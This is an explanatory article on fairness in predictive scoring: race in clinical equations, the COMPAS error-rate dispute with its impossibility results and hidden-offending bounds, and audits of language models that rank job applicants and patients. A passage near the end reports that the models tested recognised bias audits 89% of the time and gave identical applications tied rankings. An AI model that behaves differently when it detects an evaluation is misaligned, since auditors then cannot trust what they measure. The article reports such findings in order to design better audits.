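Diabetes is a more promising case because the missing facts are available from outside research. An estimated 16% of insured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 29% of uninsured Americans with the disease. The researchers assumed that uninsured people have to be sicker to get diagnosed, that nobody receives a false diagnosis, and that about 14% of adults have diabetes. From these figures they calculated how much harder diagnosis is for each group. They trained the model on diagnoses alone and checked it against blood tests.

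Ordinary models underestimated the risk, especially for uninsured people, and adding insurance status as an input made their predictions worse. The measurement model's predictions closely matched the blood tests for both insured and uninsured people. Overall accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, about the same as for a model trained on the blood tests, so the main benefit was that the model no longer understated the risk for people with poor access to care.

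If diagnosis failed at different rates by race, the same correction would need race as an input. Mikhaeil and colleagues warn that using it may break laws against treating people differently by race, and they leave the conflict unresolved.

### Race as an input in clinical scores

Doctors have argued about this since well before such models appeared. At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity, according to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026). By May 2026, medical societies had removed race and ethnicity from their standard equations for lung function, kidney function, heart risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies refused to remove them from the equations for thoracic surgery and osteoporotic fractures because they judged that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients.

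The kidney equation shows why critics wanted change. It raised the estimated kidney function of Black patients by about 16%, on the conjecture that they have more muscle and so more of the waste product that the test measures. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that this made Black patients look healthier on paper, which delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. Critics also say that such adjustments encourage doctors to see race as biology. A physician writing in Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) recalls having to ask or guess a patient's race at the end of a visit before the computer would calculate a heart risk.

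If race is associated with the record, it can help predict the record, but by the exclusion theorem it improves the forecast of illness only if its relation to illness is similar enough to its relation to the record. Defenders of race as an input therefore leave a gap when they reply that prediction requires only a statistical association. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) sets out their view, on which it doesn't matter whether race is a social category or whether anyone understands why it predicts an illness.

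The best evidence for keeping race as an input comes from a study in which another input, rather than the label, was faulty. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, followed 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States to see who developed colorectal cancer within ten years. A family history of the disease normally signals higher risk, but it helps prediction only if patients know that history and someone records it.

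| | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a family history | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Did not know | 4.4% | 7.2% |
| Developed the cancer within ten years | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Odds of cancer with a reported history, relative to those without (model with race) | 1.80 | 1.02 |

A model without race multiplied the odds by 1.26 for everyone who reported a family history. This was too little for White participants and too much for Black participants, for whom a blank entry was also weaker evidence of low risk. The model underestimated Black participants' risk, and adding race improved calibration for both groups. Adding race also raised the share of Black participants in the higher-risk half of predictions from 66.1% to 74.4%. It barely improved ranking accuracy (from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants), so the case for including race depends on calibration and on who would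 get screening. Zink and colleagues tested other explanations, including missed cancers and differences in income and insurance, and still found the pattern. They also warn that adjusting for race may not help when the label is biased.

In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained models on 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital to predict whether staff would admit the patient. Adding race as an input left accuracy at 76.8%, but it raised White patients' predicted chance of admission by an average of 1.9 percentage points and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients. The label is the staff's decision, and the data cannot show whether the Black and Hispanic patients they sent home needed a bed less than the White patients they admitted. If those sent home needed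 one just as much, a hospital that used the score to plan care would repeat its past neglect.

A score that leaves out race still depends on assumptions. Lung tests compare a patient's breath with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The older equations set a lower expected amount for Black patients, and so treated any damage from pollution or hazardous work as normal. The equations that replaced them average across racial groups. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated where this average falls between the old Black and White standards, and found that using it amounts to assuming that harmful exposures cause 62% of the gap between the two groups, though nobody chose that figure or knows whether it is right.

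The choice can also help a patient in one setting and hurt them in another. A higher expected value for lung function makes it easier for a Black patient to get a diagnosis or disability payments, but makes it harder for them to pass a fitness test for firefighting. In 1978, US regulators required a racial adjustment in lung tests for cotton workers to stop employers from turning away Black applicants.

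*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions of heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer made with and without race. Including race had a smaller clinical benefit than expected, partly because most people would get the same decision either way, according to HealthDay's *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* (2024). The benefit may be larger when care is rationed, since a small change in rank can then determine whether someone is treated. Coots and colleagues assumed that the models with race gave accurate risks, so their estimate does not cover cases where the labels are biased.

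Some developers replace race with facts about where a patient lives. The new heart-risk equations offer an optional measure of deprivation by postcode. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* rejects that substitute and keeps race in its model, because an area's average can differ from an individual's circumstances. The model's developers estimate that dropping race would understate a typical Black patient's risk by about three percentage points.

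Patients may not welcome the inputs used in place of race. In *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms*, Diao, Movva and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,750 US adults. For a hypothetical cancer score, 9% were uncomfortable with the use of race, 22% with postcode and 39% with income. Discomfort with race rose to 31% if doctors used it without asking. About 80% of respondents wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race, but about 30% of Black and Hispanic respondents wanted race left out, compared with 17% of White respondents. Only 9% of respondents remembered anyone telling them that their race had played a part in a medical decision.

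## Comparing errors across groups when the truth is hidden

A team that has chosen its outcome and inputs still has to ask whether the score's errors fall evenly across groups. The best-known argument about this concerns COMPAS, the reoffending score used in Broward County, Florida. In *Machine Bias*, an article for the American news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) accused the score of bias against Black defendants.

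In one case, police arrested an 18-year-old Black woman after she and a friend briefly took a child's bicycle and scooter. She scored 8 out of 10. Police caught a 41-year-old White man shoplifting tools. He already had convictions for armed robbery, and he scored 3. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was in prison for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10, and its maker, Northpointe, labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the analysis behind the article, counted a medium or high score as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

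| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, but rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Neither flagged nor rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share rearrested | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

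The reporters based their case on the two error rates. COMPAS had flagged Black defendants with no new arrest almost twice as often as White defendants with none, and among defendants who were arrested again, it had missed White people far more often than Black people.

Northpointe rejected the charge of bias by citing the last row. A flag meant nearly the same chance of rearrest for either group, so a judge could read it the same way for both. According to the company, as quoted in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a score meant "roughly the same chance of recidivism, regardless of race". In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected the charge, after testing whether the score was calibrated by race.

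ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* pointed out that the company was describing predictive values, while the article had reported error rates. The response also addressed the objection that medium scores should not count as a flag. When only high scores counted, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants, a wider relative gap than when medium scores were included. In another reply, ProPublica quoted the view that a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

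Both sides calculated correctly but disagreed about which fraction should be equal across groups. It is mathematically impossible for a score like COMPAS to equalise all of them.

### Why the fractions cannot all be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connected the disputed fractions in one equation. Take N people, of whom a share p has the outcome. This share is the group's *base rate*. The system correctly flags (1 − FNR) × p × N of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which follows from the definition of positive predictive value. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p) × N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

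FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
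| Wrongly flagged (so that 60% of flags are correct) | 200 | 120 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.17 |

Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 0.17 makes the groups unequal on another measure. If its FNR stays at 0.4, its PPV has to rise to about 0.78, so a flag no longer implies the same chance of having the outcome in each group. If its PPV stays at 0.6, the system has to miss about 74% of the people in that group who have the outcome.

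Setting a separate threshold for each group involves the same trade-off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of a calibrated score used for two groups. When everyone above 0.50 is flagged, the predictive values are close (73% in group A and 69% in group B), but the false positive rates are 27% and 9%, and the false negative rates are 28% and 53%. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.30 brings both of its error rates to about 27%, close to group A's. By Chouldechova's equation, only about 54% of the flagged people in group B would then have the outcome. Someone in group B with a 35% risk would also be flagged, while someone in group A with a 45% risk would not.

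No model can avoid this conflict unless the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result, summarised by Corbett-Davies and Goel, for scores without a threshold. Except in trivial cases, a calibrated score cannot have equal averages across the two groups both for people with the outcome and for people without it.

Unequal error rates matter when flagged people are penalized. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives every flagged defendant the same extra penalty. Under this rule, the average penalty among people who do not reoffend differs between groups by the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the extra penalty were 30 days in jail, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about six more days, on average, than White defendants with no new arrest.

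### Both sides measured rearrest

*Machine Bias* states in a photo caption that the young woman "did not reoffend". The evidence is that nobody charged her with a new crime. Northpointe used the same kind of evidence. In a 2009 study, the company defined recidivism as an arrest with fingerprints, a charge and a court filing. Every number in the dispute therefore concerns rearrest, which could include an arrest for driving with an expired licence but would miss a burglary by someone who was never caught.

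The record also had ordinary faults. ProPublica's reporters matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases, but a larger mistake went unnoticed for three years.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's reporters had correctly dropped people with less than two years of records and no new arrest, but had kept those whom police had rearrested. This left 998 extra rearrested people in the data. Without them, the share rearrested falls from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for White defendants. The positive predictive values fall to 55% and 49%, respectively.

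Correcting the error does not change the false positive rates, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest. The false negative rates barely change, because COMPAS had flagged the extra rearrested people about as often as the others. The central finding of *Machine Bias* therefore survives the correction, but the predictive values were inflated. Northpointe used the same data in its reply and missed the error.

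### How far hidden offences could move the error rates

Correcting the sample still leaves rearrest as the outcome. To see how groups' error rates might compare for actual offending, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the range of true error rates consistent with the recorded ones if some people reoffended without being arrested. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, they call these people *hidden recidivists*.

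Their main results use two simplifying assumptions:

- Police make no false arrests, so everyone with a new arrest did reoffend.
- The record is correct for Black defendants, so all the hidden reoffenders are White.

The researchers describe both assumptions as implausible and adopt them to keep the algebra short. A supplement extends the results to cases where they fail. The second assumption can also be read as a statement about how much more hidden offending there is among White defendants than among Black defendants. The idea that White defendants have more hidden offending fits drug crime better than violent crime, for which evidence from 16 states suggests the opposite.

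Let α be the share of White defendants who are hidden reoffenders. Let p₀₀, p₀₁, p₁₀ and p₁₁ be the shares of White defendants in the four cells of the table, where the first digit is 1 for people with a new arrest and the second is 1 for people with a flag. The bounds are:

(p₀₁ − α) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ true FPR ≤ p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

p₁₀ / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) ≤ true FNR ≤ (p₁₀ + α) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

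recorded PPV ≤ true PPV ≤ (p₁₁ + α) / (p₀₁ + p₁₁)

The recorded rearrest rate was 12 percentage points lower for White defendants than for Black defendants, so setting α at 0.12 makes the true rates of reoffending equal. Of the 2,454 White defendants, 1,488 had no new arrest, and this α implies that about 294 of those 1,488 did reoffend. Nobody knows which ones. COMPAS had flagged 349 of the 1,488 and had not flagged the other 1,139.

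At one extreme, COMPAS flagged all 294 hidden White reoffenders, so only 55 of its flags on White defendants were wrong. At the other extreme, it flagged none of them, so it missed 294 more reoffenders than the record shows. The middle column of the table is for the case where COMPAS flagged hidden White reoffenders at the same rate as the ones police caught, 52%.

| | White, all hidden reoffenders flagged | White, 52% of them flagged | White, none of them flagged | Black, as recorded |
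|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 16% | 29% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 48% | 60% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 94% | 77% | 59% | 63% |

Even at the ends of these ranges, White defendants have a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate than Black defendants. Barenstein's corrected counts give the same result. With the hidden share again set to make the true rates equal, the White false positive rate is between about 7% and 29%, and the White false negative rate is between about 34% and 64%.

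Equal base rates make it possible for all the fractions in Chouldechova's equation to be equal, but do not guarantee it. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of White defendants, and discovering more offences does not change who was flagged. The flagged share of any group equals p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same p but different flagged shares, at least one of their error rates must differ. This undermines a common reading of the equation, in which unequal error rates are a harmless by-product of unequal base rates and would vanish if the groups offended equally often.

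The gaps in error rates between Black and White defendants may well be wider for offending than for rearrest. Some White defendants may have reoffended without being rearrested. If COMPAS flagged between 23% and 52% of them, counting them as reoffenders widens both gaps. If it flagged fewer than 23%, counting them raises both error rates for White defendants, which can narrow the gap in false positive rates but widens the gap in false negative rates. If it flagged more than 52%, counting them lowers both rates, which can narrow the gap in false negative rates but widens the gap in false positive rates.

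### When groups differ in risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to comparing error rates across groups at all. Suppose a score gives everyone's true risk and a court flags anyone whose risk is above 50%, regardless of group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk, all flagged | 100 | 50 |
| People with a 20% risk, none flagged | 100 | 150 |
| False positive rate | 33% | 14% |
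| False negative rate | 25% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |

The court applied one standard to everyone, using perfect estimates of risk, and still produced error rates that resemble those of COMPAS. This happens because a false positive rate averages over everyone in a group who does not offend, including people far from the threshold, so it depends on how many members of the group have high or low risks as well as on how the court treats them. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. Unfair treatment would show up at the margin, where a court might detain one person and release another with the same risk.

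Forcing error rates to be equal can do harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel modelled the risk of violent rearrest in Broward County, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants were rearrested for violence. They supposed that society wants to detain anyone whose risk exceeds 25%. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates would then be to detain White defendants above 17% and Black defendants above 31%. (One sentence of their paper swaps these two numbers, but their argument requires this order.) Courts would detain White defendants who should be released, and would release some dangerous Black defendants, whose victims would mostly come from their own communities.

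A developer can also equalise the rates by making the score worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made a score less able to distinguish low-risk from high-risk Black defendants, and the false positive rate for Black defendants fell. It matched the White rate once the score's ranking accuracy for Black defendants had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

Heavier policing can also lower the false positive rate. Suppose police arrested another 1,000 Black residents of Broward County for minor drug offences, COMPAS rated them all low risk, and none had a new arrest. The rate for Black defendants would drop from 45% to 29%, even though COMPAS had flagged the same people.

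These examples show that unequal error rates alone cannot prove that a court applied unequal standards. But the argument assumes that each person's true risk of reoffending is known, and a score trained on arrests estimates the risk of rearrest instead. If police catch every reoffender in one group and 80% of those in another, a 50% risk of rearrest corresponds to a 50% risk of reoffending in the first group and a 62.5% risk in the second. Applying the same score threshold to both groups then sets a different threshold for the risk of reoffending in each, and testing the score's calibration against rearrest will not reveal the difference.

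In the middle column of the earlier table, 77% of flagged White defendants had reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants. If those figures were true, COMPAS would have been flagging Black defendants on weaker grounds, yet Northpointe's test would still have shown near equality. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this problem, known as label bias, "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning".

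When judged against rearrest, COMPAS passed a standard test of calibration by race. Fogliato and colleagues found that it would fail if just 20 of the 2,454 White defendants had reoffended without being rearrested and all 20 had a score of 8. When they ruled out such concentration by assuming that no more than 10% of the true reoffenders at any score had avoided rearrest, 30 such defendants were enough to make it fail.

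Hidden offending can also make a fair score look biased. Using Pennsylvania sentencing records, the same researchers built a score that overestimated White offenders' risk of rearrest. It would have passed the calibration test for reoffending if 1,001 White reoffenders, 6.9% of the true total, had escaped arrest. Correcting the score to match the arrest record might therefore introduce a bias instead of removing one.

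*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2025) argues that fairness constraints, such as a rule that error rates must be equal across groups, may correct distortions in arrest data. Critics usually object that these constraints make predictions less accurate, which the paper says treats predicting rearrest as the ideal. The paper is right that predictions can become less accurate about recorded rearrests without becoming less accurate about actual reoffending. But a constraint corrects for the distortions only if it moves the scores in the right direction and by about the right amount, and checking this requires some estimate of hidden offending. A rule that equalises error rates for rearrest also defines errors by the same faulty record.

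### Newer ways to test a comparison

The bounds are an example of *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how much a conclusion changes as an assumption becomes less true. Deriving such bounds by hand takes new algebra for each kind of error. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automated the process in *The Fragility of Fairness*. The analyst draws a causal diagram of how the recorded outcome differs from the truth, chooses a number for the size of the difference, and adds any other assumptions. A program then searches for the lowest and highest values of the fairness measure that fit the data. It needs only each person's group, recorded outcome and prediction, so an outside auditor can use it without seeing the model's inputs.

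The program reproduced the COMPAS bounds and made it easy to change the assumptions behind them. One version allowed false convictions but no hidden offences. Another assumed that, within each racial group, a reoffender's chance of getting caught did not depend on the facts used to produce the score. This assumption fixes the false negative rate at its recorded value, so the middle column above still shows 48%, and it narrows the other ranges. Fawkes and colleagues warn that such a precise result can give false security if the assumption is unrealistic. They advise first running the analysis with as few assumptions as possible, so that readers can see how much of the final precision comes from the data.

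They also examined 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness methods. All had at least one of three problems: a proxy outcome, missing people, or other decisions by the organisation that affected the outcome, such as a bank setting the interest rate on a loan when the outcome is repayment. About 60% had all three. In one dataset, mislabelling 5% of people and omitting another 5% was enough to make the worst case as bad as the measure allowed.

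The share of each group that a system flags was the most robust measure, since it hardly depends on the outcome. Error rates were more fragile, and predictive values were the most fragile. That counts against relying on Northpointe's comparison of predictive values, but robustness is a poor reason to choose a measure. The share flagged is easy to measure correctly because it doesn't reflect whether anyone deserved to be flagged.

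A comparison can also mislead when the outcome exists only for people who received a favourable decision. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a system trained to reduce the disparity among accepted people can learn to make decisions that mask the disparity in the whole population. For example, accepted applicants from two groups could repay equally often even though the lender rejected many more people who would have repaid from one group than from the other. The paper instead proposes predicting the missing outcomes with a separate model and using its predictions to limit the disparity in the whole population. The result depends on how well that model predicts outcomes for people whom the lender has always turned down.

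The auditor may not know people's race either, and may have to estimate it, for example from names and addresses. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows how errors in those estimates affect a group's measured error rates. For a false negative rate, the auditor considers the average error in estimated race among people with the outcome whom the system missed, and the same average among those it caught. If both average errors have the same sign, the auditor can calculate a limit on how far the measured rate is from the true one.

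Complaints can help when no outcome record exists. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) uses a group's share of complaints to estimate how often its members suffer harm. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the people a system scores and sends 15% of the complaints, so its members complain 1.5 times as often as average. If members who suffered harm complain at twice the average rate and the others at the average rate, the paper's method implies that half the group suffered harm. This estimate depends heavily on the complaint rates, which someone has to estimate or assume.

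### What an auditor should report

An audit should name the recorded outcome every time it gives an error rate. "False positive rate for rearrest within two years" is clumsy, but it keeps readers from mistaking rearrest for crime. The audit should also state who was left out and how long the follow-up lasted, since the error in the COMPAS data involved these details.

The four head counts for each group are more useful than any single rate because a reader can use them to calculate both error rates, the predictive value, the base rate and the flagged share, and to work out the bounds for any plausible amount of hidden offending. Publishing all four also makes it harder for a vendor to report only the one rate that happens to be equal across groups. The auditor should still say which rate matters most for the decision being made, since a wrongful detention and a missed illness cause different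 harms.

Comparisons should cover more than race. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A judge who read the score the same way for everyone would therefore have been too harsh on women.

For each finding, the audit should give the amount of hidden offending that would overturn it. The published COMPAS counts are enough to do this:

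| Finding, measured against rearrest | What would overturn it |
|---|---|
| White defendants have a lower false positive rate | About 710 hidden White reoffenders, none of them flagged |
| White defendants have a higher false negative rate | No number of hidden White reoffenders |
| The score is calibrated by race | 20 hidden White reoffenders, all with a score of 8 |

With 710 hidden reoffenders, 68% of White defendants would have reoffended, which is hard to believe when the recorded figure is 39%. The second finding holds even if every White defendant who was flagged but not rearrested had reoffended, because COMPAS would still have missed 35% of White reoffenders.

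Hidden offending among Black defendants is a greater threat to the findings on error rates. About 500 hidden Black reoffenders could close the gap in false positive rates, but only if COMPAS had flagged all of them, which would widen the gap in false negative rates. On this evidence, the pattern ProPublica reported is much more robust than the calibration the score's defenders relied on, although the infra-marginality objection to how the pattern is interpreted still applies.

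When an audit finds more errors in one group, collecting more data about its members can make the problem worse if their labels are wrong. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, adding people from the disadvantaged group sometimes made a model less fair when their labels had even a fairly weak bias, and leaving the group out of the training data altogether could work better. An auditor should therefore check how the labels were recorded before recommending more data.

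## Checking a language model that is asked about people

Everyone who argued about COMPAS judged it against a record of new arrests. A general language model, such as the kind behind ChatGPT, comes with no such record to check its answers against. A manager can paste in ten CVs, ask for the best candidate and get a ranking, even though nobody has defined "best" or shown the model how any past recruit performed.

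The ranking depends partly on the text the model learned from. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a large amount of text, so it picks up what people tend to write about good employees, sick patients and honest claimants. Later, human raters compare answers, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. Raters can tell whether an answer sounds sensible, but they can't know whether the chosen applicant would have done the job well. The ranking also depends on the wording of the question, which may be the only clue to what the manager wants.

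Suppose the call-centre company, which wants recruits who solve customers' problems, asks a chatbot to choose between two applicants. One has spent six years on a phone company's helpdesk. The other has a degree from a famous university and a CV full of words like "spearheaded". Articles and professional profiles describe many successful people in terms like the second applicant's and few in terms like the first's, so the model may pick the second and cite "leadership potential". It would then be favouring applicants who resemble people described as successful, a standard that nobody at the company chose. If those descriptions are mostly of people from one class or race, this standard puts everyone else at a disadvantage. The stated reason may not reveal the problem, because the model produces reasons from the same patterns in text.

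Models can also apply opposite goals to the same question. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) asked eight models which of two homeless households should get a scarce place in transitional housing, using ten pairs based on records from St. Louis. When the models saw only each household's estimated risk of needing homeless services again, seven consistently favoured the household at lower risk, and GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the one at higher risk. Homelessness services normally put the most vulnerable households first. When the models saw facts about the households but no risk estimates, they tended to switch between the two goals from one pair to the next. Lay volunteers in an earlier experiment did much the same, so the inconsistency comes at least partly from a question that doesn't specify the goal.

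### Stating the outcome

An organisation that wants to use a language model this way can check it in six steps, shown here for the call centre:

1. Write down the intended outcome, such as "solves most customers' problems on the first call", and choose a record to stand in for it.
2. Ask the model for each applicant's probability of that outcome instead of asking for a winner.
3. Do the same for past recruits, using only what was in their applications, and compare the probabilities with the record, separately for each group.
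4. Change only the name, or another detail that should not matter, and count how many answers change.
5. Repeat the same question several times, then reword it and put the applicants in a different order.
6. Fit a simple statistical model to the same past recruits and see whether the language model does any better.

The first step, stating the outcome, takes only a few sentences. In one prompt from *Optimal Causal Annotations* (2025), the outcome is the most stable level of housing that a client is likely to maintain over the next two years, with four defined levels that range from the street or an emergency shelter to permanent supportive housing. Because the prompt states the outcome, someone can object that it depends on how much housing the city has.

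Language models also leave open which outcome to predict when they write code for a conventional risk score. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build predictors for child welfare, health care and employment. In each case, past interventions had changed the recorded outcomes. The correct target was the outcome without intervention, which a program could estimate by training only on people who had received no intervention.

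Without a hint in the prompt, none of the six older models' programs did this for child welfare or health care. Five models available in September 2026 got it right in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of health-care responses and 78% of employment responses. When the prompt stated the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, the success rate was 99–100%. The newer models nearly always got it right when the prompt described only the intervention and how staff would use the predictions.

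The newer models' explanations were often better than their code. In 57% of their child-welfare responses without a hint, the text acknowledged that past decisions affect outcomes but the program did not deal with this, so a reviewer has to read the program. A person also needs to choose the outcome before the model suggests one. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which 92% of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that researchers had randomly assigned their AI agent to favour.

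### Testing the probabilities

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 language models by asking them whether people in a US census survey earned more than $50,000. Most of the larger models had a ranking accuracy of about 0.85. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, reached 0.79, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.90. Both had learned from 1.5 million survey responses, none of which the language models had seen.

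The models' probabilities were much worse than their rankings. When GPT-4o mini chose between two answers, its probabilities for them were off by 0.24 on average. The error fell to 0.05 when the researchers asked it for a number instead. Calibration could also differ by race. The worst model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored Black respondents 0.17 lower on average than Asian respondents who were equally likely to have a high income.

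Those models are now old, but *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), a later study of 31 datasets, also found that models often ranked people well but gave probabilities that were consistently too high or too low. An organisation with enough recorded outcomes can correct this kind of error by rescaling the scores. A single correction for everyone would leave a gap between groups, so the comparison has to be separate for each group.

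This test judges the language model against a record, with whatever faults the record has.

### Changing only the name

Before changing a name or any other detail, the auditor has to decide which details should make no difference. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, argue that researchers often skip this step and go straight from a vague worry about bias to a benchmark. They propose defining unfairness by the benefit or harm at stake, the *morally decisive* factors that can justify treating people differently, and the *morally arbitrary* factors that cannot. Under this definition, a system is fair if people with the same decisive factors have the same chances of the benefit or harm, whatever their arbitrary factors. This can be written as F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d), where F is the distribution of the benefit b, d is a level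 of the decisive factors, and s and s′ are any two groups defined by arbitrary factors.

The auditor must decide which factors are relevant to a decision and which are arbitrary, because the definition doesn't specify them. For example, income is decisive for a housing benefit claim but arbitrary for a scan after a head injury, so a model that responds to income may be right in the first case and unfair in the second.

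Swapping names tests the condition directly, because it keeps the decisive factors fixed and changes an arbitrary one. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, built 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs. The two applications in a pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. They asked 14 models to answer yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant. The two models with the largest gaps show how to read the results:

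| | GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes only for the White name | 953 pairs | about 1,460 pairs |
| Yes only for the Black name | 443 pairs | about 2,180 pairs |
| Pairs in which the name changed the answer | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| Average gap | 2.1 points in favour of White names | 3.0 points in favour of Black names |

The other 12 models, all from 2024 or later, had no significant gap or a smaller one in favour of Black names. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, and most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 in the panel, so it provides the only evidence for the earlier generation.

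The third row of the table matters as much as the fourth, because swaps that help some applicants and hurt others cancel out in the average even though each applicant's result depended on a name. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a related problem in nearly one million CV summaries by four models. When the name changed, the facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative wording shifted, mostly in the extreme cases. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, its decisions were unstable in both directions, which an audit of average gaps could miss.

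Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions or rankings of four people. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, applicants with Black names got ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference barely distinguishable from zero.

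A finding of "no gap" is informative only if the test could have detected one, so Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. The test measured an artificial gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty of the size an earlier study had reported, but they could not do so in lending or triage. Being listed first raised a person's ranking by 0.11 places, an effect about as large as any group difference they measured.

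The models could also recognise an obvious test. When four applications were identical except for the names, every model always ranked them equal, and when asked openly what the request was for, models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference, but they make such a comparison useless. The solution was to vary the quality of the applications as well, and give each racial group every level of quality and every place in the list equally often. The gap then shows up only across many lists, and no single list looks like a test.

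### Group gaps in medical advice

Medical studies have found larger gaps, mostly in older models. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 versions of each of 205 emergency patients' cases, varying race and sex, and asked seven models to rate the urgency of each version from 1 (most urgent) to 5. For the same symptoms, GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average of 2.38 and White men 3.05. When told to reason step by step, it gave averages of 2.51 and 2.74. White men had the lowest priority, or tied for it, in three of the seven models. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant gaps by race or sex.

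Income, sexual orientation and gender identity are worth changing as well as race and sex. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and more often advised no further tests for those described as low-income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models also recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups.

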